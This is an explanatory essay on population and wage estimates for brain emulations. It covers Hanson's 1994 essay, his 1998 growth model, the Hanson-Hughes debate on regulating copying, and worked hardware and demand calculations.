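# How many digital workers? Population estimates from the economics of brain emulation

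## What a brain emulation is and how a population of them is counted

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but people have written about the economics of emulation since at least 1994, mainly because the model would be a file that could be copied. A firm with the file of one good lawyer could start a second copy as soon as it had a computer free to run it, instead of waiting for someone to grow up and go through law school. The main published estimates of how many emulations would be running are in the billions or trillions, and they rest on a fairly simple method.

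Most of this work is by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He set out the idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and later expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). "Upload" is the older word for an emulation, and "em" is Hanson's abbreviation.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed an expert workshop in Oxford, gives the standard technical description. First, a laboratory fixes the brain tissue chemically, cuts it into thin sections and images them finely enough to show each cell and its connections. This scan destroys the original brain. Researchers then need a mathematical model for each type of brain cell. According to *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), the model must take the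 signals coming into a cell and yield the signals going out and the change in the cell's internal state. One model serves every cell of its type, and the scan supplies the settings for each individual cell. Finally, a computer links the modelled cells in the pattern of the original brain and runs them with a robotic or virtual body, so that the emulation can see, hear and act.

Emulating a brain does not require a theory of intelligence. Hanson compared it to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, as long as he knows the language it is written in. Sandberg and Bostrom say the knowledge needed for emulation is a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Their example is rhythmic firing across groups of neurons, which some neuroscientists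 think helps to bind concepts together. If the rhythm arises from the properties of single neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce it even if no one understands what it is for.

This was the idea's main appeal to people who thought artificial intelligence was very hard. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson guessed that the best chance of achieving advanced machine intelligence within a century was to copy the brain and give up, for now, on understanding the mind.

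Sandberg and Bostrom concede, however, that emulation needs some functional understanding, since without it researchers could not tell which data matter or test whether a model is right. They also assume scale separation, meaning that at some size scale, the finer events no longer matter individually and a summary of them is enough. Software that emulates an old computer relies on the same assumption when it reproduces the bits but not the electric currents. Fluid turbulence has no such scale, and if the brain has none either, they write, whole brain emulation is infeasible. If the brain does have one, that scale determines the level of detail the model needs (spiking neurons, the electrical behaviour of parts of cells, or chemistry), and finer levels need far more computing.

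An emulation differs from a simulation, which only has to match outward results. Sandberg and Bostrom put the difference in symbols. Let a system have a state x that changes by a rule f, given inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rule F and output function G simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if F is also the same as the system's rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Strictly, no model could meet this test for a chaotic system, because tiny differences in the starting state grow into large ones. The standard for brain emulation is therefore softer and requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain.

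*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary model is a small example of a trained model, an AI system that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from copying a brain. Emulation matters for the economics because the copy should be able to do everything the person can do, including work that nobody thought to record.

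Current work is still very far from this. Zanichelli and colleagues report complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. For humans, the largest piece mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford project plans to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, and notes doubts about the project's feasibility. Every population estimate is therefore conditional on emulations existing. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that they exist and are cheap to make, then applies standard results from economics and other fields.

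### What counts as one

Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible degrees of success in emulating a brain. An "individual brain emulation" keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain. Higher levels include, in order, an emulation that can fill a normal human job, one that is conscious in the way the person was, and one that is the same person. The economic argument requires only that emulations can fill normal jobs, since an employer can use the contracts an emulated lawyer drafts whether or not the lawyer is conscious.

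Hanson also assumes that, in the early period he analyses, nobody can extract part of an emulation, such as the part that does music, or merge two copies that have diverged. This keeps the counting simple because each running copy is one whole worker, with the original's memories up to the moment of copying and its own experiences afterwards. All the copies descended from one scanned person make up a clan. A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired.

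Headcount is the number of separate copies running at one time, whatever their speed. It excludes stored files, which do no work and use no processor until someone starts them. Including them would greatly inflate the count. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own experience, so a single long-lived worker would leave behind millions of files.

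### The physical limit

How many copies could run at once? Write:

- H for the total hardware available, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of computing speed);
- c for the cost per copy, here the FLOP/s that one copy needs to run at human speed;
- s for the average speed of the copies relative to a human.

Then

headcount = H / (c × s)

If an economy has 10^24 FLOP/s of hardware and one copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at human speed (s = 1), the hardware can run 10^24 / 10^15 = 10^9 copies at once, or one billion.

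Both inputs are round numbers, but neither is absurd. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million Nvidia H100 chips was in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. One H100 performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work, so 10^24 FLOP/s is about sixty times the capacity of that stock. For c, the compute each copy needs, Joe Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain does. His conclusion is about matching the brain's performance by any method, and copying a brain cell by cell could take much more, depending on the level of detail. The number of copies is inversely proportional to c, so if a copy needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the estimate falls from a billion to a million.

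The formula also assumes that a copy running twice as fast takes twice the hardware. Hanson thinks this proportion probably holds from at least a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If so, the same hardware could run a billion copies at human speed or a million copies at a thousand times human speed, and the headcount alone would not reveal that the two populations get through the same amount of thinking. Speed-weighted population corrects for this. It is the headcount multiplied by the average speed, so an emulation at 1,000 times human speed counts as 1,000. Multiplying both sides of the formula by s gives

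speed-weighted population = H / c

and the speed drops out. Anyone who wants to know how much labour a stock of hardware could supply can therefore ignore speed, provided that the proportion holds. Anyone who wants to know how many individuals there are cannot.

A computer has to hold the model in memory as well as run it, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that for mammal brains, memory and the links between chips are now tighter constraints than processing speed. They estimate that a mouse brain needs around 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so one emulated mouse would need the memory of four to seven chips. Counting emulated mice by FLOP/s alone would therefore give a number several times too high. The formula still works, but H and c should refer to whichever resource runs out first.

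### The economic limit

A copy is worth running only while its work brings in more than the rent on its hardware. Employers, or the emulations themselves, will therefore add copies only until one more copy's work would bring in no more than that rent, even if there is room for a billion.

The value of another copy's work falls because other things stay scarce. A million more contract lawyers, for example, do not create a million more contracts. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes the general argument that where production depends on scarce inputs that investment cannot quickly expand, each added worker contributes less.

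Population estimates depend heavily on what is assumed about demand, meaning how quickly the value of an additional worker falls as the workforce grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a billion copies are at work, the last of them adds $10,000 a year to output, and the hardware for one copy rents for $1,000 a year. Adding copies is profitable until the last one adds only $1,000. The workforce reaches that point at 100 billion copies if the value of the last worker halves each time the workforce quadruples, but at 10 billion if it halves each time the workforce doubles.

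The rent, however, depends on how much hardware exists, which links the economic limit to the physical one. If the world in the example has hardware for only one billion copies, employers will bid against each other for it until the rent reaches $10,000, and the hardware's owners will collect nearly everything the copies earn. A rent that far above the cost of making computers is a strong reason to make more of them. As factories do so, the rent falls back and the population moves towards the larger figure. I expect physical capacity to be the limit soon after the first emulations, and demand to matter more later. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson has the population growing as fast as factories can make the hardware.

 

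Competition between copies then sets their pay. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave the wage for any type of job as a sum, which in symbols is

wage = h + T/n + m

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one copy, T is the cost of training one emulation for the job, n is the number of copies made after the training, and m is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. Training that costs $10 million adds $10 to the price of each copy if it is spread over a million copies. With many copies and close competitors, the last two terms shrink and the wage approaches h.

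An emulation's subsistence wage is one that just covers h, the rent of its hardware and utilities. A human's subsistence wage buys the food and shelter needed to stay alive, whereas an emulation's depends on the price of computing and falls as that price falls. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, concludes that the speed-weighted population grows even faster than the emulation economy, because each unit of income pays for more and more running minds. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of h once the emulations competing for jobs come from a thousand scanned people and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available.

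All of this requires that nothing else restrain copying. Bryan Caplan's 2016 review of the book at Econlib quotes Hanson's conditions that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new openings, and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. A law against copying, or a clan that limited its numbers to protect its pay, would stop the growth while another copy was still worth more than its rent.

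An estimate of the population needs a stock of hardware, a cost per copy, the speed at which copies run and some account of the demand for labour. If it leaves out demand, it gives only an upper limit, the number of copies that could run if someone were willing to pay for all of them. An estimate without the hardware stock can predict wages, perhaps correctly, but not whether a million or a trillion workers earn them.

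## Hanson's 1994 essay: copying until pay falls to the cost of hardware

Hanson published *If Uploads Come First* in 1994 in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of radical future technology. The essay argues that the number of emulations would keep rising until pay fell to about the cost of their hardware, and it works out how small and frugal an emulation might be. It does not estimate how many emulations the world would run.

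Hanson's argument depends on emulation arriving before human-level artificial intelligence, while labour is still valuable. He counts labour as valuable if losing a substantial fraction of the workforce would reduce economic output by a substantial fraction. If software could already do a lawyer's job more cheaply, nobody would pay to copy the lawyer.

### The contract lawyer

Imagine an emulated contract lawyer who does not mind either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy will start from nothing. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she expects the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether it can afford some minimum standard of living. He gives the condition in words. In symbols, she agrees when

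w + iE ≥ b

where w is the yearly wage the copy can expect, E is the wealth it starts with, i is the interest rate, and b is the smallest income that makes its life worth living.

E can be negative, which allows copying to spread quickly. Suppose a new brain and body cost $20,000, lenders charge 10% a year, and the lawyer thinks $3,000 a year is enough to live on. A copy that borrows the whole price owes $2,000 a year in interest, so its life is worth living at any wage of $5,000 or more. If contract lawyers currently earn $100,000, the lender takes very little risk. Nobody has to save up for a copy or give it anything. The wage threshold falls if the lawyer would enjoy the company and rises if she dislikes the competition.

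Hanson accepts that most emulations might refuse such offers. But a lawyer who refuses only limits the number of her own copies. Say 100,000 contract lawyers earn $100,000 each, and one of them has a threshold of $5,000. She makes copies, each copy gets the same offer and has the same threshold, and the copying continues until a contract lawyer earns only $5,000. At that price clients might want a million lawyers. The others cannot or will not work for so little, so they leave, and the trade ends up with ten times as many lawyers as before, nearly all of them copies of one woman. (The wage here is a price for finished work, as a footnote in the essay points out. A lawyer with a higher threshold could still win if she drafted contracts proportionally faster.)

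I made up the figure of a million, and it depends on clients having that much work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) argues that demand for work, more than computing power, will limit how many digital minds people build.

In another footnote, Hanson sets the condition that emulations must not organise to keep wages up, which he repeats in *The Age of Em*. This condition is important because copies of one person are unusually well placed to conspire, since each knows how the others think. Hanson expects some clans to centralise the decision about how many copies to make so that they can control prices. The argument therefore holds only if several clans can do the same work or each copy decides for itself. With billions of people to scan, it should be easy to find several competent contract lawyers with low thresholds. It would be harder to meet the condition in a trade where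 one person is far better than everyone else.

If no emulation knows a trade, someone will lend the money for a copy to learn it, provided the wage exceeds an emulation's minimum by enough to repay the training. The copies then share the cost of that training, as in Hanson's later wage formula. He compares this to the economics of software. In IEEE Spectrum he later gave rough figures of many billions of dollars to build the first emulation, perhaps millions for the first copy, and thousands or less for the millionth. As with software, the seller has to charge more than the cost of one more copy for long enough to recover the initial cost, so pay in a newly learned trade would stay above hardware cost for a while.

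Emulations could also be pirated. If thieves stole one copy of an emulation, they might make millions more and work them as slaves, so Hanson expects emulations to be somewhat paranoid about security. Minds may wear out after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience. If so, a clan would keep a backup from before that age and train new workers from it.

If scanning a brain is expensive and copying the result is cheap, the earliest emulations will have an advantage, because they will have more experience and a proven record by the time others arrive. Hanson supposes in the essay that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson (2000) argued that most of the first emulations would be corporate projects, because running them would be profitable well before most individuals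 could afford to have themselves emulated without destroying their brains. In 2008, in IEEE Spectrum, he wrote of trillions of copies of each of a few very docile minds, if docile minds proved the most productive. He gives no calculation for either the billions or the trillions.

Several things would slow the fall in pay. Early emulations would have clumsy bodies or none, so they would start with work such as mathematics and writing novels, and janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. People learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and at first those colleagues would be humans moving at human speed. A large clan would also lack diversity of thought, which would hurt it in creative work, though Hanson thinks standardised workers might have an advantage in contract law, where they could build a shared reputation. These frictions affect how fast pay falls and in which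 trades first, but not the level at which it settles.

### Where pay stops falling

Hanson describes two limits at which copying could stop. Copying reaches a values limit when almost no capable emulation thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. It reaches a subsistence limit when emulations cannot live on less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their productivity so much that they could not afford even that lower standard.

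The lowest pay that workers would accept could be far above the cost of running them. If hardware and utilities cost $1,000 a year but nobody able to do the work would accept a life on less than $20,000, copying would stop once pay fell to $20,000. The population would then be much smaller than if pay fell to $1,000.

Hanson agrees that today's values would stop pay from falling to subsistence, since few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for that little. He makes a Darwinian argument that those values would not last, drawing on Hansson and Stuart's *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990). That paper presents an economic model in which people's preferences are subject to natural selection and population size depends on those preferences. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximise biological fitness, and the population is the largest the environment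 can support.

Humans today are not in that equilibrium. Hanson attributes this to wealth per person having risen for only about a dozen generations, too short a time for inherited values to adapt. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that has averaged nine children per family for a century, as the kind of minority that could eventually dominate. For emulations, a generation lasts only as long as it takes to make a copy, and the copy starts with exactly the same values as its original.

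This could happen quickly. If 999 of 1,000 emulations never copy themselves and one doubles her numbers every month, she has 1,024 copies after ten months and outnumbers everyone else. After twenty months she makes up 99.9% of the population, and its typical values are hers even though nobody's values have changed. Hanson thinks lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable people with extreme or pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. He also raises the possibility of changing values by force, with drug-like modifications or torture and repeated trials from the same saved copy. He does not advocate this and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

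In the long run, selection favours whatever gives a line of copies the highest return on its investments, including investments in skills and leisure, so it would not make emulations as poor as possible. Emulations that copied themselves wildly just because they liked having copies would be numerous for a time, then lose out to lines that invested better. Rest would survive if it improved work enough to make up for the time it took, while luxuries without such a return would disappear. The fear of ending would also disappear, because an emulation that regards the end of a short-lived copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening can take risky opportunities that others turn down. Children would be rare, since a copied adult can start work at once.

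The first half of this argument is strong because it needs only that people differ in the wage they would accept and that those who accept less are free to copy themselves. The second half, that pay falls all the way to hardware cost, also requires that someone very productive is, or becomes, willing to live on almost nothing and still does excellent work. Hansson and Stuart's equilibrium does not settle this, because it describes where selection ends up and not how long it takes to get there. Hanson expects the period to end once someone builds human-level AI at a competitive cost or learns to modify minds substantially, although he thinks it may last a long time as fast emulations experience it.

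### Billions in one high-rise

Hanson bases his physical estimates on the assumption that a brain model running at human speed needs 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. He then puts the model in a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall. This body would move about 260 times as fast as ours, so its brain would have to run faster to match, using about 16 watts. With enough power and cooling, billions of these people could live and work in a single high-rise with plenty of room.

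In his 2012 talk, Hanson explained that a mind feels at home in a body whose movements match its reaction time, so an emulation 16 times faster than a human should be about 16 times shorter. An emulation 7 millimetres tall is about 260 times shorter than a 1.8-metre person, so by this rule it should be about 260 times faster.

The power comes from a design by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology. Drexler's computer would calculate with sliding rods about a nanometre wide, whose knobs block or release one another. According to Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, one processor of this kind would perform about 10^9 operations per second on about 60 nanowatts. One mind at human speed would therefore need

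10^15 / 10^9 = 10^6 processors

10^6 × 60 nanowatts = 0.06 watts

and at 260 times human speed it would need 260 × 0.06, or about 16 watts, which is Hanson's figure. A living brain uses about 20 watts, so at the same speed the emulation would need roughly a three-hundredth of the power.

The hardware would also barely fit inside the head. With the dimensions Freitas gives, the processors for the faster mind would occupy about 0.02 cubic millimetres and the memory another 0.04. A human brain scaled down to fit a 7-millimetre body would occupy about 0.08 cubic millimetres.

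The Empire State Building would also have enough space. Its volume is about a million cubic metres, or one litre for each of a billion inhabitants. A litre fills a cube 10 centimetres on a side, which would feel like a room about 26 metres high to someone 7 millimetres tall.

Supplying power and cooling would be much harder. A billion such minds would draw 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors, and all of it would turn into heat inside one building. If the cooling water warmed by 20°C as it passed through, it would have to flow at about 190 cubic metres per second, nearly three times the average flow of the Thames in London. "Billions" would need several times as much power and water. Hanson notes that bigger, slower bodies could run much cooler with reversible computers, which recover most of the energy that ordinary computing turns into heat. *Nanomedicine* reports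 a suggestion by Ralph Merkle, another nanotechnology researcher, that nearly reversible operation could cut the energy per instruction by a factor of at least 100, though the clock would run slower.

Weighted by speed, a billion minds running at 260 times human speed count as 260 billion. The same processors could instead run 260 billion separate minds at human speed, but only with 260 times as much memory, because each mind needs its own 10^15 bits at any speed.

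All of these figures depend on a machine that Freitas described as not yet built. An Nvidia H100 AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second and draws up to about 700 watts, more than 10,000 times as much as Drexler's design would need for the same rate. The comparison is rough because an operation on an AI chip is not quite the same as an instruction. By this estimate, 16 gigawatts of such chips would run about 23 million minds at human speed, rather than 260 billion. The lawyer's reasoning about whether to copy herself is the same on either machine, but she could afford far fewer copies on today's chips.

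### Could politics stop it?

Hanson expected people who already resent competition from foreign workers to react far more strongly to what he called "machine-people" with strange values, and he thought governments might forbid emulation or restrict copying. He argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulation until some country allowed it, and that people might copy in secret even under a world government. He also thought delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. If voters insisted on action, he preferred a tax on emulations and copies, with the proceeds going to those who would otherwise lose. He acknowledged in a footnote that, if each copy is counted as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

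James Hughes, a bioethicist, attacked the essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* as a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected on a mailing list in 2006, and the two argued for weeks. Hanson and Hughes (2007) published an edited version with closing remarks, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Much of it is about whether Hughes had read the essay fairly. Hanson said he had written the essay over a Christmas break, in his first year as a graduate student in economics, and had followed the usual practice of first analysing a case with little regulation. Marcelo Rinesi, another participant, found the conclusions reasonable in a world "devoid of legal, societal or other restrictions", but stressed that they depended heavily on that qualification. Hanson agreed that the model was meant to work this way.

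Hughes's main objection was that the essay treated falling pay as a fact of nature, when governments regulate pay all the time. He proposed redistribution, a basic income and labour laws for emulations, such as a 50-hour limit on the working week and a rule that they spend at least 30% of their processor time on themselves. Hanson replied that where workers are this cheap to copy, a law can raise their pay far above the cost of a copy only by preventing most of the copies from existing. Hughes agreed, and compared this to the way compulsory schooling reduced the economic incentive to have children by keeping them out of the factories. The 30% rule would have a less drastic effect, however, raising the hardware cost of an hour's work by only about 43%.

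The two men largely agreed about the economics but disagreed about whether it would be wrong to prevent the copies. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so a limit on copying does not wrong the people it prevents from being made. Hanson thought it good to create lives worth living, and that the loss of vast numbers of them should count against a high-wage policy, though not decisively. He added that he had never found the "repugnant conclusion" repugnant. Philosophers use this term for the view that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one.

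Hanson also pressed Hughes to say who the poor would be. A million copies on tiny wages are each among the poorest people alive, but they belong to one of the most successful clans. Hughes first answered that taking from the rich and giving to the poor would be enough. He later called the question a really serious problem and wondered whether a legislature might need one chamber to represent personalities and another to represent bodies.

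Two invited commentators questioned the scenario itself. David Brin, a novelist, suggested that the owners of the computers could tax rapid copying, or make the emulations' world so complex that a few carefully raised offspring would do better than masses of copies. Giulio Prisco expected people to merge, exchange memories and move between biological and digital forms, leaving no clear line between humans and emulations. In that case, a headcount would have little meaning.

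Hanson and Hughes came closest to estimating what regulation could achieve when they discussed enforcement. Hanson imagined that running an emulation costs $1 a year and the law sets a minimum wage of $100. An emulation called John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 employees, who would legally cost him $1,000,000 a year. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself instead, they cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and they are unlikely to complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer capable of running an emulation efficiently, or else know how many workers each product requires. They would have to do this everywhere, since a single "free wage zone" would undo the policy. Hanson concluded that enforcement would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

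Hughes concluded from this that states should be stronger, and he expected technology to make surveillance cheaper, as automatic cameras have done for speeding. Hanson instead doubted that regulation could hold pay above about ten times its unregulated level. He kept this view, later writing in IEEE Spectrum that modest enforcement could maintain only modest restrictions. He also told io9 that the few places quickest to adopt emulation-friendly practices would soon dominate the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that industry run by AI and robots could expand rapidly if only a few countries allowed it, even if others resisted.

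*Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds a more unpleasant objection to high wages. It quotes the economist Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, which arose mainly in the 16th century, when land became plentiful and labour scarce. Enslaving a worker is profitable only if a free one costs much more than food and shelter. The post argues that if an emulation costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100, some people will copy others against their will and run the copies on hidden computers.

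Hanson's enforcement argument depends partly on the hardware, and becomes stronger as computing gets cheaper. On Drexler's machines, John Smith's 10,000 copies would draw about 600 watts at human speed, less than a microwave oven, and he could hide them in a cupboard. On chips like the H100 they would draw about 7 megawatts and need a data centre, which an inspector could find from the electricity company's records. The figure of $1 a year also assumes machines that use very little power, since a 700-watt chip running all year uses about $600 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the first emulations need large computers that use a lot of power, governments could probably restrict their numbers for some time without inspecting every home.

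In the earlier example of a billion copies, a tenfold fall in pay multiplied the workforce by ten or by a hundred, depending on demand. Regulation that held pay at ten times its unregulated level, the most Hanson thought might be achievable, could therefore cut any population estimate to a tenth or a hundredth.

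## Hanson's growth model: how fast the number of machine workers rises

Hanson's 1994 essay explains why copying would push pay down to the cost of hardware, but it has no equation for how many workers there would be at that point or how quickly their number would grow. He supplied most of such an equation in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998), which he announced on a mailing list in September 1998 as a formal analysis of "uploads or AIs". The revised paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, is usually dated 2001.

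The paper covers any machine that can do a human's job. How the machine works doesn't affect the results, which depend mainly on the price of the hardware that runs one worker and how fast that price is falling.

### Output, workers and machines

Economists often describe an economy with a production function, an equation that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Hanson's is

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^g

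Y is yearly output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is everything else that people can accumulate, including factories, roads and education. The exponents a, b and g set how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.25, for example, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%, so one more worker adds about a quarter of the average output per worker. In general, one more worker adds aY/L, which economists call the marginal product of labour. In a competitive market, this equals the wage.

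Labour has two parts:

L = H + U

Here H is human labour (in the earlier headcount formula it was hardware), and U is labour by machines that can replace humans. Ordinary computers count towards M, since they make people more productive and so raise their wages, while machine workers count towards U because they compete with people. Because L measures work done, U is the number of machine workers weighted by their speed.

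Hanson chose exponents that add up to less than one, so doubling every input does not quite double output. The gap between their sum and one can be interpreted as the share of output that depends on things nobody can make more of, such as land.

### When a machine worker is worth building

Suppose the hardware for one worker costs P. An investor could have earned the interest rate I on that money elsewhere, so the hardware must earn at least I × P a year. It must also make up for its falling resale value, since identical hardware will be cheaper next year. If p is the growth rate of the price, which is negative, that loss is −p × P a year. Investors therefore build machine workers once

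aY/L = (I − p)P

The left side is the wage and the right side is the yearly rent on the hardware.

Hanson assumes that hardware prices halve every two years, which is a fall of about 29% a year, or a continuous rate of 0.347. All the growth rates below are also continuous. If the interest rate is 0.5, hardware costing $1,000 must earn $847 a year in rent, of which $500 covers interest and $347 covers lost value. About 40% of the rent therefore covers the loss from buying now instead of waiting for a lower price.

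As long as the wage is below the rent, nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. Once the wage reaches the rent, new machine workers keep the two equal, so wages fall with the price of hardware, including for humans, even if they cannot live on them. Hanson points out that people could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the capital. Recent models of trained AI have a similar wage condition.

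On the mailing list, Joe Jenkins asked whether the model assumed that the machines were slaves. Hanson replied that it did not and that slavery would not change the results. The investor receives the rent in both cases, because a free machine repays the loan that financed it and an owned machine hands its pay to its owner.

### From a hardware price to a population

Rearranging the investment condition gives the number of workers:

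L = aY / [(I − p)P]

Hanson's paper contains all the parts of this formula, but he does not write it out this way or calculate a headcount from it. Only as an illustration, suppose output is $100 trillion a year, a is 0.25 and the interest rate is 0.5. Wages then total $25 trillion a year. If the hardware for one worker costs $1,000 and rents for $847 a year, this total pays for about 29.5 billion workers. Subtracting 3.5 billion humans leaves about 26 billion machines. If the hardware costs $10, the rent is $8.47 and the economy employs about 2.95 trillion workers.

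Total pay is $25 trillion in both cases, and the machines' hardware is worth about $26 trillion in the first and $29.5 trillion in the second. For an economy of a given size, then, the difference between billions and trillions of workers comes entirely from the assumed price of hardware. Someone can predict trillions rather than billions without assuming that employers will pay more for work in total.

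By the same figures, nobody builds machine workers until the price of hardware falls to roughly $8,400. At that price the hardware rents for about $7,100 a year, which is the wage when only the 3.5 billion humans are working. This assumes an interest rate of 0.5, which fits an economy that is already growing very fast. At a more ordinary rate of 0.1, the same hardware would rent for less, and the first machine workers would pay for themselves at about $16,000.

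Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that hardware able to match one human brain cost about $15,000. They divided Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by the computing a dollar of machine-learning hardware could deliver. Nobody had the necessary software in 2023, but hardware prices were already close to the model's starting point if that much computing is enough for one worker.

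### From 4.3% to 45% a year

For his main calculation, Hanson sets a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and g at 0.02. He assumes the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. He calls these values conservative.

The growth rate of output is the growth of technology plus the growth of each input multiplied by its exponent. When the economy grows steadily, K grows as fast as output. The stock of computers grows faster, at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which hardware gets cheaper, because each dollar buys more of them every year. Calling the growth rate of output y, before machine workers appear

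y = 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.5y + 0.02 × (y + 0.347)

which gives y = 0.0207 / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. World output doubles every 16 years, a familiar rate.

Once investors can buy labour as hardware, it grows like the stock of computers:

y = 0.01 + 0.25 × (y + 0.347) + 0.5y + 0.02 × (y + 0.347)

Now y = 0.1037 / 0.23, or 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months. The numerator is larger because a quarter of the economy's inputs now gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the denominator is smaller because extra output can buy extra workers, who produce more output. Human population growth no longer appears in the formula.

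Machine labour grows even faster, at about 0.45 + 0.35, or 80% a year, compounded continuously. The workforce therefore multiplies by 2.2 each year and doubles in a little over ten months. It would grow from 29.5 billion workers to 2.95 trillion in less than six years. By then the economy's output would be 13 or 14 times larger, and the price of hardware for one worker would have fallen from $1,000 to about $135. An estimate of the emulation population therefore needs a date as well as a price, because the population could grow from billions to trillions within a decade.

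The 45% figure is quite sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised all three by 20%, and lowered the growth of technology enough to keep the growth rate before machines about the same, output doubled in less than six months. Almost all of the difference comes from the denominator, which shrinks from 0.23 to 0.076. If the exponents added up to one, the denominator would be zero and there would be no steady growth rate.

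Hanson's treatment of education probably makes the estimate too low for emulations. He counts schooling as part of K, so labour's exponent is only 0.25, even though he later put wages at about two-thirds of income in rich countries in IEEE Spectrum. But copying an emulation also copies its schooling. If most schooling were counted as part of the worker, with a at 0.6 and b at only 0.15, the same equation would give growth of 98% a year.

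### Human jobs, gradual takeover and learning

Some customers may want a human to serve them, perhaps for the status it gives. Hanson supposes that these jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 and that machines compete for the remaining 0.20. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. In the $100 trillion example, with hardware at $1,000, there would be about 24 billion machine workers. Human wages would start at about $1,400, a fifth of their old level, but would rise with the economy and pass the old level after five to six years. A fairly small reserve of human jobs would therefore affect people's wages much more than the number of machines.

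In the simplest model, machines become able to take every job at the same moment. Hanson's next version ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than machines. At any time, machines do all the jobs below a border in this ranking, and humans do all the jobs above it. Human wages rise while the border moves slowly, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. Wages eventually fall if the human advantage has an upper limit.

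Hanson gives an example in which the human advantage is three times greater in the 75th-percentile job than in the 25th. Machines could then go from doing a quarter of jobs to three-quarters in four years. This requires the ratio of output per person to the rent on a machine to rise ninefold. It must rise threefold to overcome the greater human advantage, and threefold again because humans now share a third as many jobs. Over four years, hardware falls to a quarter of its price and output per person, growing at an average of 22% a year, rises by a factor of 2.2, so the ratio rises almost ninefold.

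Emulations should take over faster than that. In his 2008 article, Hanson pictured jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea, with the tasks humans do best on higher ground. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so the sea would reach a wide plateau that a small further rise would flood. Because advantage would differ so little between jobs, output per person divided by rent would have to rise only threefold, which takes about two years at the same rates.

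Another version of the model separates hardware from software, and education from raw labour, with similar results. It treats software like equipment, so a larger machine workforce needs more software. This fits emulations poorly, since a million copies can use the same file, and it probably makes the model's estimates more conservative than necessary.

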